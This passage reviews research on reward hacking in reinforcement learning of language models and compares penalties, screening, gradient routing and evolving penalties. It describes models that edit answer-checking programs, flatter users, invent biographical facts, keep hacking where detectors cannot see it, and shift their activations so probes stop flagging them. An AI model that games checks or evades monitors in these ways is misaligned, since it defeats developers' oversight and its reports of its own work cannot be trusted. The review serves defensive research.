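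Another approach is to judge an example by what the model would learn from it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) train two temporary copies of an agent, one with a new experience and one without, and discard the experience if including it lowers the agent's predicted future reward. In four small grid games and three simulated robot tasks, their agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In principle, this method could exclude an example that is acceptable in itself but encourages a bad habit. But it requires initial experience without hacks, and training temporary copies of a large language model for each doubtful example would take a lot of compute.

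### How large a penalty needs to be

*Steering RL Training* describes a run in which penalising flagged hacks failed even though 90% of the labels were right. A detected hack lost 3.0 of its 3.5 reward, keeping only the 0.5 for format, while a missed hack kept all 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, so training continued to reinforce hacking on problems the model couldn't solve.

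False positives also matter, because they lower the reward of honest attempts. Let c be the share of hacks that the detector catches, f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, P the penalty, and s the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. A hack then earns 3.5 − cP on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − fP. Hacking pays better when

$$s < 1 - \frac{(c - f)\,P}{3}$$

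The table applies this formula to labels with random errors, assuming the detector is equally accurate on hacks and honest attempts. The second and third columns use a penalty of 3.0.

| Label accuracy | Average reward for a hack | Hacking pays if the solve rate is below | Penalty needed to make hacks score below honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0% | more than 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 20% | more than 3.75 |
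| 70% | 1.4 | 60% | more than 7.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 100% | no penalty is enough |

Wong and colleagues give a similar calculation for labels that are 90% accurate. When hacking began, the model was solving about 35% of problems, so an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, compared with 0.8 for a hack. But on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, an honest attempt would earn only 0.35, less than a hack would.

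Easier training problems should therefore reduce the incentive to hack. Wong and colleagues tested this with an easier problem set, of which the model initially solved 49%, compared with 20% of the standard set. With no detector, the model learned to hack in all runs on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Doubling the training on the easier set to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

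Raising the penalty is riskier, because the penalty needed to deter hacking could prevent the model from learning the task. With labels that are 70% accurate, the detector would flag 30% of correct solutions, and a penalty of 7.5 would reduce the reward for each of these from 3.5 to −4.0.

### Graded penalties, threshold penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1:

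- A graded penalty grows with the score, so a response that is only slightly suspicious still loses some reward.
- A threshold penalty subtracts a fixed amount if the score exceeds a threshold, and nothing otherwise.
- Screening removes every response whose score exceeds a threshold.

They also varied the threshold and set the penalty's weight to half, one or two times the reward for a correct solution. Generally, the larger the penalties were relative to the rest of the reward, the fewer runs hacked (correlation −0.65). Penalties at half weight, or with a threshold so high that the detector caught few hacks, didn't reduce hacking.

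But with the graded penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model returned only wrong answers, many of which made no attempt at the problem. The maximum penalty at this weight was 6.0, so a difference of 0.5 in the detector's score changed the reward as much as solving the problem did. If every response in a group is wrong, only the penalty separates their rewards, and the update reinforces the wrong answers with the lowest detector scores. The degeneration resembles the collapse into inaction among penalised agents, except that in the example run that Wong and colleagues describe, nearly all the flags were false positives.

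The threshold penalty avoids much of this pressure because it treats all scores below the threshold alike. Degeneration was also rare, occurring in 12 of the 670 training runs, all on the programming task. Two of the 12 gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse of those two runs mainly to that reward.

Lowering the threshold catches more hacks but can damage the detector. In one run with a low threshold, a probe initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false positives. The model never learned to hack, but the probe caught only 48% of a separate set of hacks after training, down from 89% before. A developer who checked only the model's outputs would see no fault and would not know that the probe had become much worse at detecting hacks.

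### Why the advice differs for probes and model judges

Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the detector is a probe. A probe reads the activations of the model being trained, and training can change them. A penalty gives a higher reward to responses with lower probe scores, even when all of them are wrong, so it can push the activations towards values that the probe doesn't flag. Screening doesn't use the score in the reward. In the experiments, it prevented this shift completely, although the model still hacked in some runs because the probe missed certain hacks from the start.

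A model judge reads only the text, so protecting the activations doesn't help it. Wong and colleagues found no benefit from screening with judges and recommend a more capable judge that flags a high share of hacks. Before training, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 both classified about 85% of a fixed set of responses correctly. After training, however, models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. The researchers caution that they tested only a few judges. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved results with Qwen3-235B but worsened them with GLM 5.1.

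A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work, because models can learn to satisfy it while still misbehaving, which they can't do by exploiting random errors. Simulated detectors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. The random errors in Zeng and colleagues' experiment therefore probably did less harm than a real judge's errors would at the same rate.

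A penalty can also give a developer false confidence. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B with a detector that recognised only some hacks. A penalty eliminated the hacks the detector could recognise, but the model still hacked undetected in about 26% of attempts.

Their alternative keeps flagged trajectories in training without penalising them. The researchers add two sets of new parameters to the model. Flagged trajectories update only one set, which the researchers delete after training, while other trajectories update both. Before the deletion, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never did, and its solve rate on problems without a loophole was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

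In a control run, all trajectories updated both sets of parameters, and deleting the same set left hacking at about 22%, so directing flagged trajectories to separate parameters made a clear difference. However, the method also trained the model on a second collection of coding problems without a loophole, and a developer may not have such a collection.

### Results for medical advice and biographies

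Wong and colleagues applied their recommendations to two tasks without programming tests. They lowered the detectors' thresholds and replaced some hard training examples with easier ones. They also used screening with the probes and a more capable model as the judge.

In the medical task, each patient's question ended with a suggested answer, and half of these suggestions were wrong. The model earned 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. This partial credit encourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Compared with training without a detector, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 22.4 percentage points with the improved probe and 23.2 with the improved judge. Both rates matched those of models trained without the partial credit. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe but didn't fall with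 the judge.

The probe achieved this with many false positives. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of sycophantic answers in a test set and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% and wrongly flagged 48%. Such a detector is usable for screening because a false positive only means discarding an example. With a penalty, the model would have lost reward on nearly half of its acceptable answers.

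In the biography task, the model wrote one paragraph about a famous person. The reward combined detail, factual correctness and quality, with double weight on detail. The model learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced the rate of hallucinated biographies by 86.2 points, compared with only 9 for the improved probe. The table shows average scores on new biographies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Correctness is the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports.

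| Version of Qwen3-4B | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with double weight on detail, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| The same, with the improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| The same, with the improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The judge stopped the model from inventing facts wholesale, but correctness was only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the reward used equal weights. If a developer can find and fix the fault in the reward, doing so is better than detecting its effects.

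The probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the hallucinated biographies that appeared during training, so most of these hacks still received the inflated reward. It had caught 68% on its own training data. Screening and easier examples slightly weakened the probe's effect in this task, so the advice to screen with probes doesn't always hold.

### Discarding hacks before reinforcement learning

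*Countdown-Code*, described in the first section, compares penalties with filtering before RL. The model must reach a target number in an arithmetic puzzle, but it can also edit the program that checks its answer. For the supervised data, the researchers kept 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the check, and about 1.2% of these had passed by hacking.

These few examples had a large effect. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wasn't one of them, but after fine-tuning on the 15,599 solutions and the same reinforcement learning, it hacked in 96.3% of test responses. Filtering out the hacks prevented this and gave the highest true reward of any intervention, about 0.78.

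Penalties reduced hacking in a model that had already learned from the hacks. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer that failed the check earned 0, and a hack earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties kept hacking below 20%, and larger ones reduced it more. Even under the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25, more than an honest failure. Such penalties can still work when the model solves most problems, because an honest attempt then earns more on average than a hack.

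Instructions in the prompt suppressed hacking with a greater loss of true reward. The true reward was near 0.40 with a mild instruction not to change the check, and zero with a stricter one. Hacking stayed below 20% in both cases, so a developer who measured only hacking would have missed this loss.

The penalties also reduced hacking outside the puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the researchers gave the model some of the tests and measured what share of the solutions that passed them were hacks. The share was 38% without a penalty and 15% with the largest penalty. On harder LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%. A model judge identified the hacks, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels. Even with the largest penalty, the HumanEval share was well above the 3% measured before training, so the penalty didn't remove all the hacking the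 model had learned.

Filtering requires one accurate check of the supervised data, while a penalty requires a detector throughout reinforcement learning. In the *Countdown-Code* environment, comparing files was enough to detect hacking, because the model couldn't hack without editing one. The paper recommends filtering when the developer can check the data, and penalties otherwise.

Using both is reasonable, since two of the eight models learned to hack without any fine-tuning on examples of it. Hacks that persist can greatly reduce a model's true accuracy. In a maths experiment in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 48.4% when trained without a loophole, but only 5.7% when trained with a loophole and no countermeasure.

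### What may carry over to instruction following

These studies measure reward hacking and task performance. They don't report scores on instruction-following benchmarks, so they can't show that either penalties or screening improves instruction following.

Perfect screening is likely to fail in instruction following too, because the failure depends on which examples remain in the data, whatever the task. Suppose a model often ends its responses by claiming to have met every requirement, and a developer discards only the responses where the claim is false. Responses where the claim is true stay in the data and earn the full reward, so the claim may become more common, including where it is false. Penalising the claim in every response would avoid this, and RIFL in effect does so by requiring a clean response.

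Penalties should also work less well here when instructions are difficult. If a model rarely satisfies an instruction honestly, an empty response that passes the checks can earn more reward on average than a real attempt, even if the judge catches most such responses. A developer could respond with a better judge, a larger penalty or easier instructions. The results with Qwen3-4B suggest trying easier instructions before a much larger penalty, because easier instructions reduced hacking without punishing any acceptable response.

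The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over to other models and tasks. Both comparisons of penalties with screening used the same 4-billion-parameter model, which answered without a reasoning trace. The programming task also provided exact labels, which don't exist for constraints such as tone.

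## Adding new penalties while training runs

Developers chose most of the penalties described so far before training began. These penalties go out of date, because training changes the model's behaviour and can introduce faults that nobody expected. A developer can instead write new penalties during the run, based on what the model has started to do.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) call their version of this idea Dynalize in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. An earlier example is *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model for long research tasks and, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), generated negative rules for reward hacking as it appeared in training.

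Dynalize works with a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. If the model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If r₁ is 0.5 higher than r₂, that chance is 62%. Such models can capture qualities that are hard to write down, but they also score some habits too highly, and training then makes those habits more common.

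### How a new pattern becomes a penalty

1. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer receives 32 replies from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward-model scores, whether each reply scored above or below its group's average, and the current penalties.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in the higher-scoring replies, since the reward model already discourages the lower-scoring ones. For each flaw it writes a title and a description, and cites examples. A candidate needs evidence from at least two prompts.
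3. A second check discards any candidate that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty per round enters the buffer, which is the list of active penalties.
4. A smaller model judges every new reply against the whole buffer in a single pass.
5. The program retires a penalty when none of the sampled replies in a step triggers it.

The proposer and the buffer updates run in the background, so training doesn't wait for them. A reply's reward is

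$$R = s - \lambda n$$

where s is the reward model's score and n is the number of penalties in the buffer that the judge finds the reply has triggered. Baldo and colleagues set λ, the cost of each flag, to 0.5. Their advantage is the reward minus the group average.

The table works through an invented group of four replies.

| Reply | Reward-model score | Penalties triggered | Reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
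|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.40 | −0.23 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.20 | +0.18 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.03 |

Reply A goes from the most reinforced to the most discouraged. Reply B still has a positive advantage because its high score outweighs one penalty. A penalty that all four replies triggered would leave the advantages unchanged, so it has to be added before the behaviour appears in every reply.

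### Results in counselling and fiction

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, with GLM 5.2 as the proposer and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the fiction task, the model wrote short stories, and the reward model had been trained on human preferences between stories. The only baseline was the same training without penalties.

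Separate benchmarks measured quality. MindEval rates counselling conversations with simulated patients on a scale of 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task and training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
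| Fiction, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. Dynalize's benchmark scores also fell from their peaks, so it slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Dynalize's best checkpoint scored 0.23 points higher in counselling and 3.2 points higher in fiction than the baseline's best checkpoint, where a developer could have ended the baseline run.

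GLM 5.2 served as proposer, simulated patient and benchmark judge, so it could have favoured replies that suited its own penalties. Two other judges rated the same conversations and gave Dynalize similar or larger leads late in training, but each comparison used only one run per method. Most of the counselling penalties concern added length, and the MindEval judge had guidelines on length, so a plain length penalty, which Baldo and colleagues didn't test, might have produced part of the gain.

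Dynalize's improvement over the baseline was mainly in style. On MindEval's scale for natural, unformulaic communication, Dynalize averaged 3.66 late in training, compared with 3.29 for the baseline's best checkpoint. On clinical accuracy, Dynalize scored 3.73 and the baseline 3.66.

### Which behaviours disappeared and which persisted

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose similarly until a penalty for such openings entered the buffer. This timing is good evidence that the penalty itself caused the change.

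The proposer found 20 behaviours to penalise in counselling. The most common ones became much rarer but persisted at a low rate to the end of the run. They included crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler. Five rarer behaviours vanished within a few steps, and their penalties left the buffer. The five included heavy use of dashes and repeated reassurance that an exercise needn't be done perfectly.

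The buffer tends to grow because penalties for persistent behaviours stay active while the proposer adds more. These behaviours may persist partly because, as with Reply B in the example, a reply is still rewarded despite its penalty whenever the reward model scores it highly enough.

A behaviour may persist after its penalty is retired. If the program checks only the 32 replies in the proposer's sample, a behaviour present in 2% of replies would be absent from the sample about half the time. A check of the full batch of 512 would almost never miss it. The published description could mean either. In the fiction run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again at step 45.

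The check for duplicates also let several similar penalties through. Five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or a technique works. If several were active together, a reply could lose 0.5 more than once for the same explanation. *AMARIS* (2026), another system that revises its criteria during training, keeps a fixed core set and a small adaptive set. It tells the model that edits them to merge or delete overlapping criteria, and it caps their total weight.

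At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the baseline matched at least one of the 20 descriptions. They averaged more than four matches each, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize. Dynalize's training used the same judge and list, so these counts show that the penalties suppressed the behaviours they targeted. The separate benchmarks are better evidence that the replies improved.

### Patterns in the reasoning

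The reward model scored only the final reply, but repeated patterns also appeared in the reasoning traces. In the fiction baseline, the share of traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues explain that the model writes its reply with the reasoning in context, so patterns rewarded in the reply may transfer to the reasoning. The update also usually reinforces the reasoning itself.

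Their example shows that rewarding replies can change the reasoning, so keeping reasoning traces away from graders doesn't stop the reward from shaping the traces. The example is weaker evidence that a pattern moves from the replies to the reasoning, because a story would have little reason to name the forum.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

A reward model that scores each reply in isolation cannot detect that the previous three also began with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore trained the counselling model on conversations containing up to four of its own replies, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and the average of these scores was the reward. With Dynalize, each distinct penalty counted once per conversation.

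The baseline's MindEval score again rose and then fell, while Dynalize's stayed high. The proposer found some of the same habits, including stacked questions and menus of options, so letting the reward model see earlier replies didn't prevent them.

They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. Each new pair matched a well-rated reply that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one penalty. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and training on the new reward model alone produced the same rise and decline.

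Baldo and colleagues say the penalties in this run were mostly different from earlier ones, and they conclude that a model will find new weaknesses after developers correct the old ones. One penalty is for a new fault, replies as short as "Night." But at least six of the 15 resemble earlier penalties, including one for stacked questions that has the same title as before. The extra data may simply have failed to correct the old weaknesses.

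### Changing the criteria instead

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add new criteria to the reward during training, but no penalties. For fiction, they wrote 13 criteria in advance, beginning with whether the story fulfils the prompt. A new criterion enters every 100 steps and takes half the weight, while the earlier ones share the other half. They chose this interval because the overall quality of models trained on a single criterion peaked at about step 100, even though the models kept improving on that criterion.

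For each prompt, the model writes eight stories. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on each active criterion, and a story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven it beats. The scores below measure how much the stories repeat sequences of words.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Repetition score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 |
| Trained with the whole rubric from the start | 13.58 |
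| Trained with Rubric Curriculum RL | 7.52 |

None of the criteria mention repetition, so this shows that a better reward can reduce an unwanted habit without a detector for it, whereas the fixed repetition penalties described earlier need one. The changing criteria may not be the cause, because the method also used pairwise comparisons, while the comparison model received an absolute score for each story. There are no repetition scores for either change alone.

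The quality results suggest that pairwise comparisons mattered more than the curriculum. Training with the fixed rubric produced stories that beat the original model's 57.5% of the time with absolute scores and 69.6% with pairwise comparisons. Adding the curriculum raised the win rate to 73.9% with pairwise comparisons but lowered it to 55.7% with absolute scores. Three random orders of the criteria did at least as well as the planned one.

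### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit of mentioning goblins spread through several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to teach the model to follow a "Nerdy" personality instruction. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

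The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. As mentions increased in training samples with the Nerdy instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI also found many examples of these mentions in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward introduces a habit and developers then strengthen it by reusing the model's outputs as training examples.

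OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

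OpenAI's account mentions no new penalty. OpenAI dealt with the cause by removing the faulty reward. This is possible when a separate reward encourages the habit, but much harder when the preference is part of a large reward model. Dynalize might also have been slow to detect the goblins. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of containing a word, the chance that a sample contains it under at least two of the 16 prompts is about 4% per round. If each reply has a 5% chance, this rises to about 47%.

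### Cost, control and instruction following

With 512 replies per step, Dynalize's judge reads about 100,000 replies over 200 steps, while the proposer runs only about 40 times. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't say how much it slowed training. Checking all penalties in one pass saves time, but Zeng and colleagues found that a judge misses more failures when it checks many constraints at once. Detection could therefore get worse as the buffer of penalties grows. Detectors can also stop working as training changes the model.

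The number of comparisons the curriculum requires grows roughly with the square of the group size. Eight stories form 28 pairs per criterion, which makes 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are active. Sixteen stories would form 120 pairs per criterion.

In Dynalize, a language model called the proposer decides what is unwanted, and no person approves the penalty before it takes effect. The proposer is instructed to suggest no penalties rather than penalise genuinely good replies, but some of its decisions are debatable. One penalty applies to replies that restate the patient's words for three or more sentences before asking a question. Restatement is an ordinary counselling technique, and a reward model based on psychologists' preferences had favoured these replies. The proposer may have been right that the model being trained overused restatement, but no clinician checked whether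 it did.

Developers sometimes have to use judgement because the same action can be good in one case and evasive in another. Cursor, which makes coding software, found that its Composer model had learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Cursor still wanted the model to ask about ambiguous requests, so it couldn't penalise every question. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making edits less often, and changed the reward.

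Baldo and colleagues report no results on an instruction-following benchmark. Their penalties could conflict with instructions. One from the multi-turn run targets numbered steps, with no exception for a patient who asks for them. A useful test would include such requests and compare Dynalize with a fixed list of penalties.

Motwani and colleagues asked three people to judge instruction following in 500 pairs of stories. The judges preferred the curriculum-trained model's stories to the original model's 65.0% of the time. This is direct evidence of a benefit, but fulfilling the prompt was a training criterion, and the human comparison didn't include the model trained on the fixed rubric. On a benchmark that requires ten given elements in each story, the full method scored 80.9, the fixed rubric with absolute scores 80.3, and the fixed rubric with pairwise comparisons 82.0.

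## Whether rejection narrows what a model does

Developers write rejection rules to make a fault rarer, but acceptable behaviour can become rarer too. MiMo's language penalty gave the model a reason to switch to English, penalised agents collapsed into inaction, and some programming runs degenerated into wrong answers. Narrowing of this kind takes three forms:

- *Loss of variety*: the model reaches its answers by fewer routes.
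- *Needless avoidance*: the model stops doing something acceptable, such as answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.
- *Lost skills*: the model gets worse at tasks that training didn't include.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Researchers usually measure variety by entropy or by how often the model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Entropy is easy to record during training, but it also rises when the model spreads probability over nonsense, such as the garbled text that Hou and colleagues had to penalise.

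Success within k attempts, called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model writes n responses to a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n are all wrong. If one of four responses is correct, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

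Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 50% and the second 20%. With eight attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 83%. Pass@k can therefore be used to detect a loss that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. But it measures whether problems are solved, not how, so a model can lose one of two good methods without any change in its score.

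Researchers measure needless avoidance by the rate at which the model refuses requests it should fulfil. They report this rate alongside the rate of harmful answers, because lowering one can raise the other. To detect lost skills, they choose kinds of task that the training left out and test the model on them before and after training.

### Learning from accepted or rejected trajectories

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effect of rewarding successes from that of penalising failures. They trained some copies of a model only on its correct responses, with a reward of +1, and others only on its incorrect responses, with a reward of −1. Training used 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each.

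Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct responses alone improved its accuracy on single attempts but made its responses less varied. With more than eight attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the original model. Its entropy also dropped quickly. The copy trained only on incorrect responses kept its entropy close to the original level. It did better than the original model on single attempts and at least about as well with 256. Training with GRPO, which uses both kinds of response, left entropy between those of the other two copies, and the resulting model solved fewer problems than the original with 256 attempts.

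The cause lies in how an update redistributes probability. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the model samples token y and receives reward R, the gradient analysis by Zhu and colleagues implies that the logit of each token v changes in proportion to

$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} R\,(1 - \pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ -R\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

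where π is the token's current probability. Suppose that at one point in a solution the model can begin method A, begin method B or make a mistake, and that both methods lead to the correct answer. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.5.

| | Method A | Method B | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| After rewarding method A | 59.4% | 23.9% | 16.7% |
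| After penalising the mistake | 57.1% | 31.0% | 11.9% |

Suppose a model can solve a problem by method A or method B, or make a mistake. Rewarding method A lowers the probability of everything else, and method B loses more than the mistake does. Penalising the mistake raises the probability of both methods, roughly in proportion to how likely they already were.

Method B would become more probable if the model sampled it, and over a very large number of samples both methods would. But training uses small groups. A correct method with a probability of 5% is absent from about two-thirds of groups of eight, and its probability falls whenever the update rewards another method in its absence. The model then samples it less often, so later updates have fewer chances to reinforce it.

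Penalising failures moves probability to other outputs that the model was already likely to produce, so it refines existing knowledge but can't supply a solution that the model never produces. The outputs that gain probability may also have other faults, which could help explain why the model that Ward and colleagues penalised for detectable hacks went on using undetected ones.

The harm from using only accepted responses also varies with the model. On Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode off, training on correct responses alone didn't improve accuracy even on single attempts. Training on incorrect responses alone gave 94.0% on the MATH test set with one attempt and 98.0% with 64 attempts. GRPO gave 93.9% and 98.2%, so GRPO lost no variety here by this measure.

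### How well accepted-only training works

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, also tested training on accepted responses alone, and their results look more favourable. Their simplest method, RAFT, samples four responses per problem, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. RAFT++ adds the usual limits on how much one batch of samples can change the model. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

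| Method | Responses used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | all | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | all | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | all, from prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but its entropy fell quickly and GRPO later overtook it. The scores are averages over single attempts, so they can't show whether RAFT++ lost the ability to solve problems on a later try. The two studies are compatible, since a model can be nearly as accurate on a typical attempt and still give less varied answers.

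Models with the same accuracy can have very different entropy. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) used several algorithms to train a model that answers questions about images. The versions trained with GRPO and DAPO both scored 54.3 on average across five kinds of task, but average entropy was 0.50 with GRPO and 0.22 with DAPO.

The findings conflict more directly on problems where every attempt fails. Reinforce, the plain algorithm in the table, gives each wrong response −1 and doesn't subtract the group average, so it lowers the probability of every response to such a problem. Xiong and colleagues found that this can do serious harm. GRPO makes no update on these groups because their rewards are all equal, and they attribute most of its advantage over Reinforce to this. Reinforce-Rej also drops these groups, along with those in which every attempt succeeds. But the copies that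 Zhu and colleagues trained only on incorrect responses did well without such a filter.

The two studies differ in the number of attempts per problem. At a success rate of 20%, four attempts all fail 41% of the time and eight attempts only 17%, so Xiong and colleagues, who used four, would have had more groups with no successful attempt on equally hard problems. They also took their training problems from a different collection. Neither study varied these factors, so this explanation is untested.

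The effect of a rejection rule depends partly on which trajectories remain in the update. When only flagged trajectories are screened out, the model still learns from ordinary failures, which receive negative advantages. Supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set, by contrast, teaches the model only to imitate accepted examples. Wang and colleagues took extra steps to preserve entropy in this setting.

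### Turning failures into successes

A failed response may still meet some of an instruction's constraints. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make use of such responses with Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), which rewrites the instruction so that the response counts as a success.

The earlier request was for a thunderstorm described in three paragraphs, without commas, in the tone of a sports commentator. During training, a model might write three paragraphs in the right tone but use commas.

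1. The model writes six responses, and each receives 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. This response gets 0.
2. The training program selects two failed responses to replay.
3. It removes the constraints that each selected response broke. The instruction now asks only for three paragraphs and a commentator's tone.
4. The response gets a reward of 1 under the rewritten instruction.
5. The update uses both the original pair and the rewritten one.

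Training therefore includes the same text as a success under one instruction and a failure under another that differs only in banning commas. This identifies the violated constraint more precisely than a reward of two-thirds would. It also provides successes on instructions where every original attempt failed.

To choose which failures to replay, the program scores each response by

$$F = \sum_t H_t + \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{constraints met}}{\text{all constraints}}, \qquad \lambda = 2 \times 1.05^{s}$$

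where H_t is the model's entropy at token t and s is the training step. Early in training, the score favours responses written with high uncertainty, which keeps unusual attempts in the data. Later it favours near misses. The shift is slow because the entropy term is a sum over all tokens. A 300-token response with an average entropy of 0.3 scores 90 on it, while meeting every constraint adds only 2 at the start and about 263 after 100 steps. The sum also favours long responses, although response length didn't grow in training.

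Zhang and colleagues compared HiR with two alternatives. One uses a reward equal to the share of constraints met, and the other is a version of HiR that replays randomly chosen failures. The table shows each method's average score across seven instruction-following benchmarks, calculated from their published results.

| Model | Before | Share of constraints | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
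| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.5 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 61.2 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

Even random replay accounts for between half and about 70% of HiR's lead over the simpler reward. The MulDimIF benchmark inflates the averages because the training set included data from the benchmark's authors. Excluding MulDimIF, HiR still leads by roughly 2.5 to 3 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the softer constraints in both training and evaluation, but HiR also leads by 3.6 to 4.2 points on IFBench, where programs grade the responses.

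There is little sign of narrowing. For Qwen3-4B, as the number of attempts grew, pass@k stayed above that of both the original model and the version trained with the simpler reward. Scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge changed by between −2.4 and +2.8 points. The evidence comes from a few small models, but it suggests that learning from partial successes can improve instruction following without the loss of variety seen in accepted-only training on maths.

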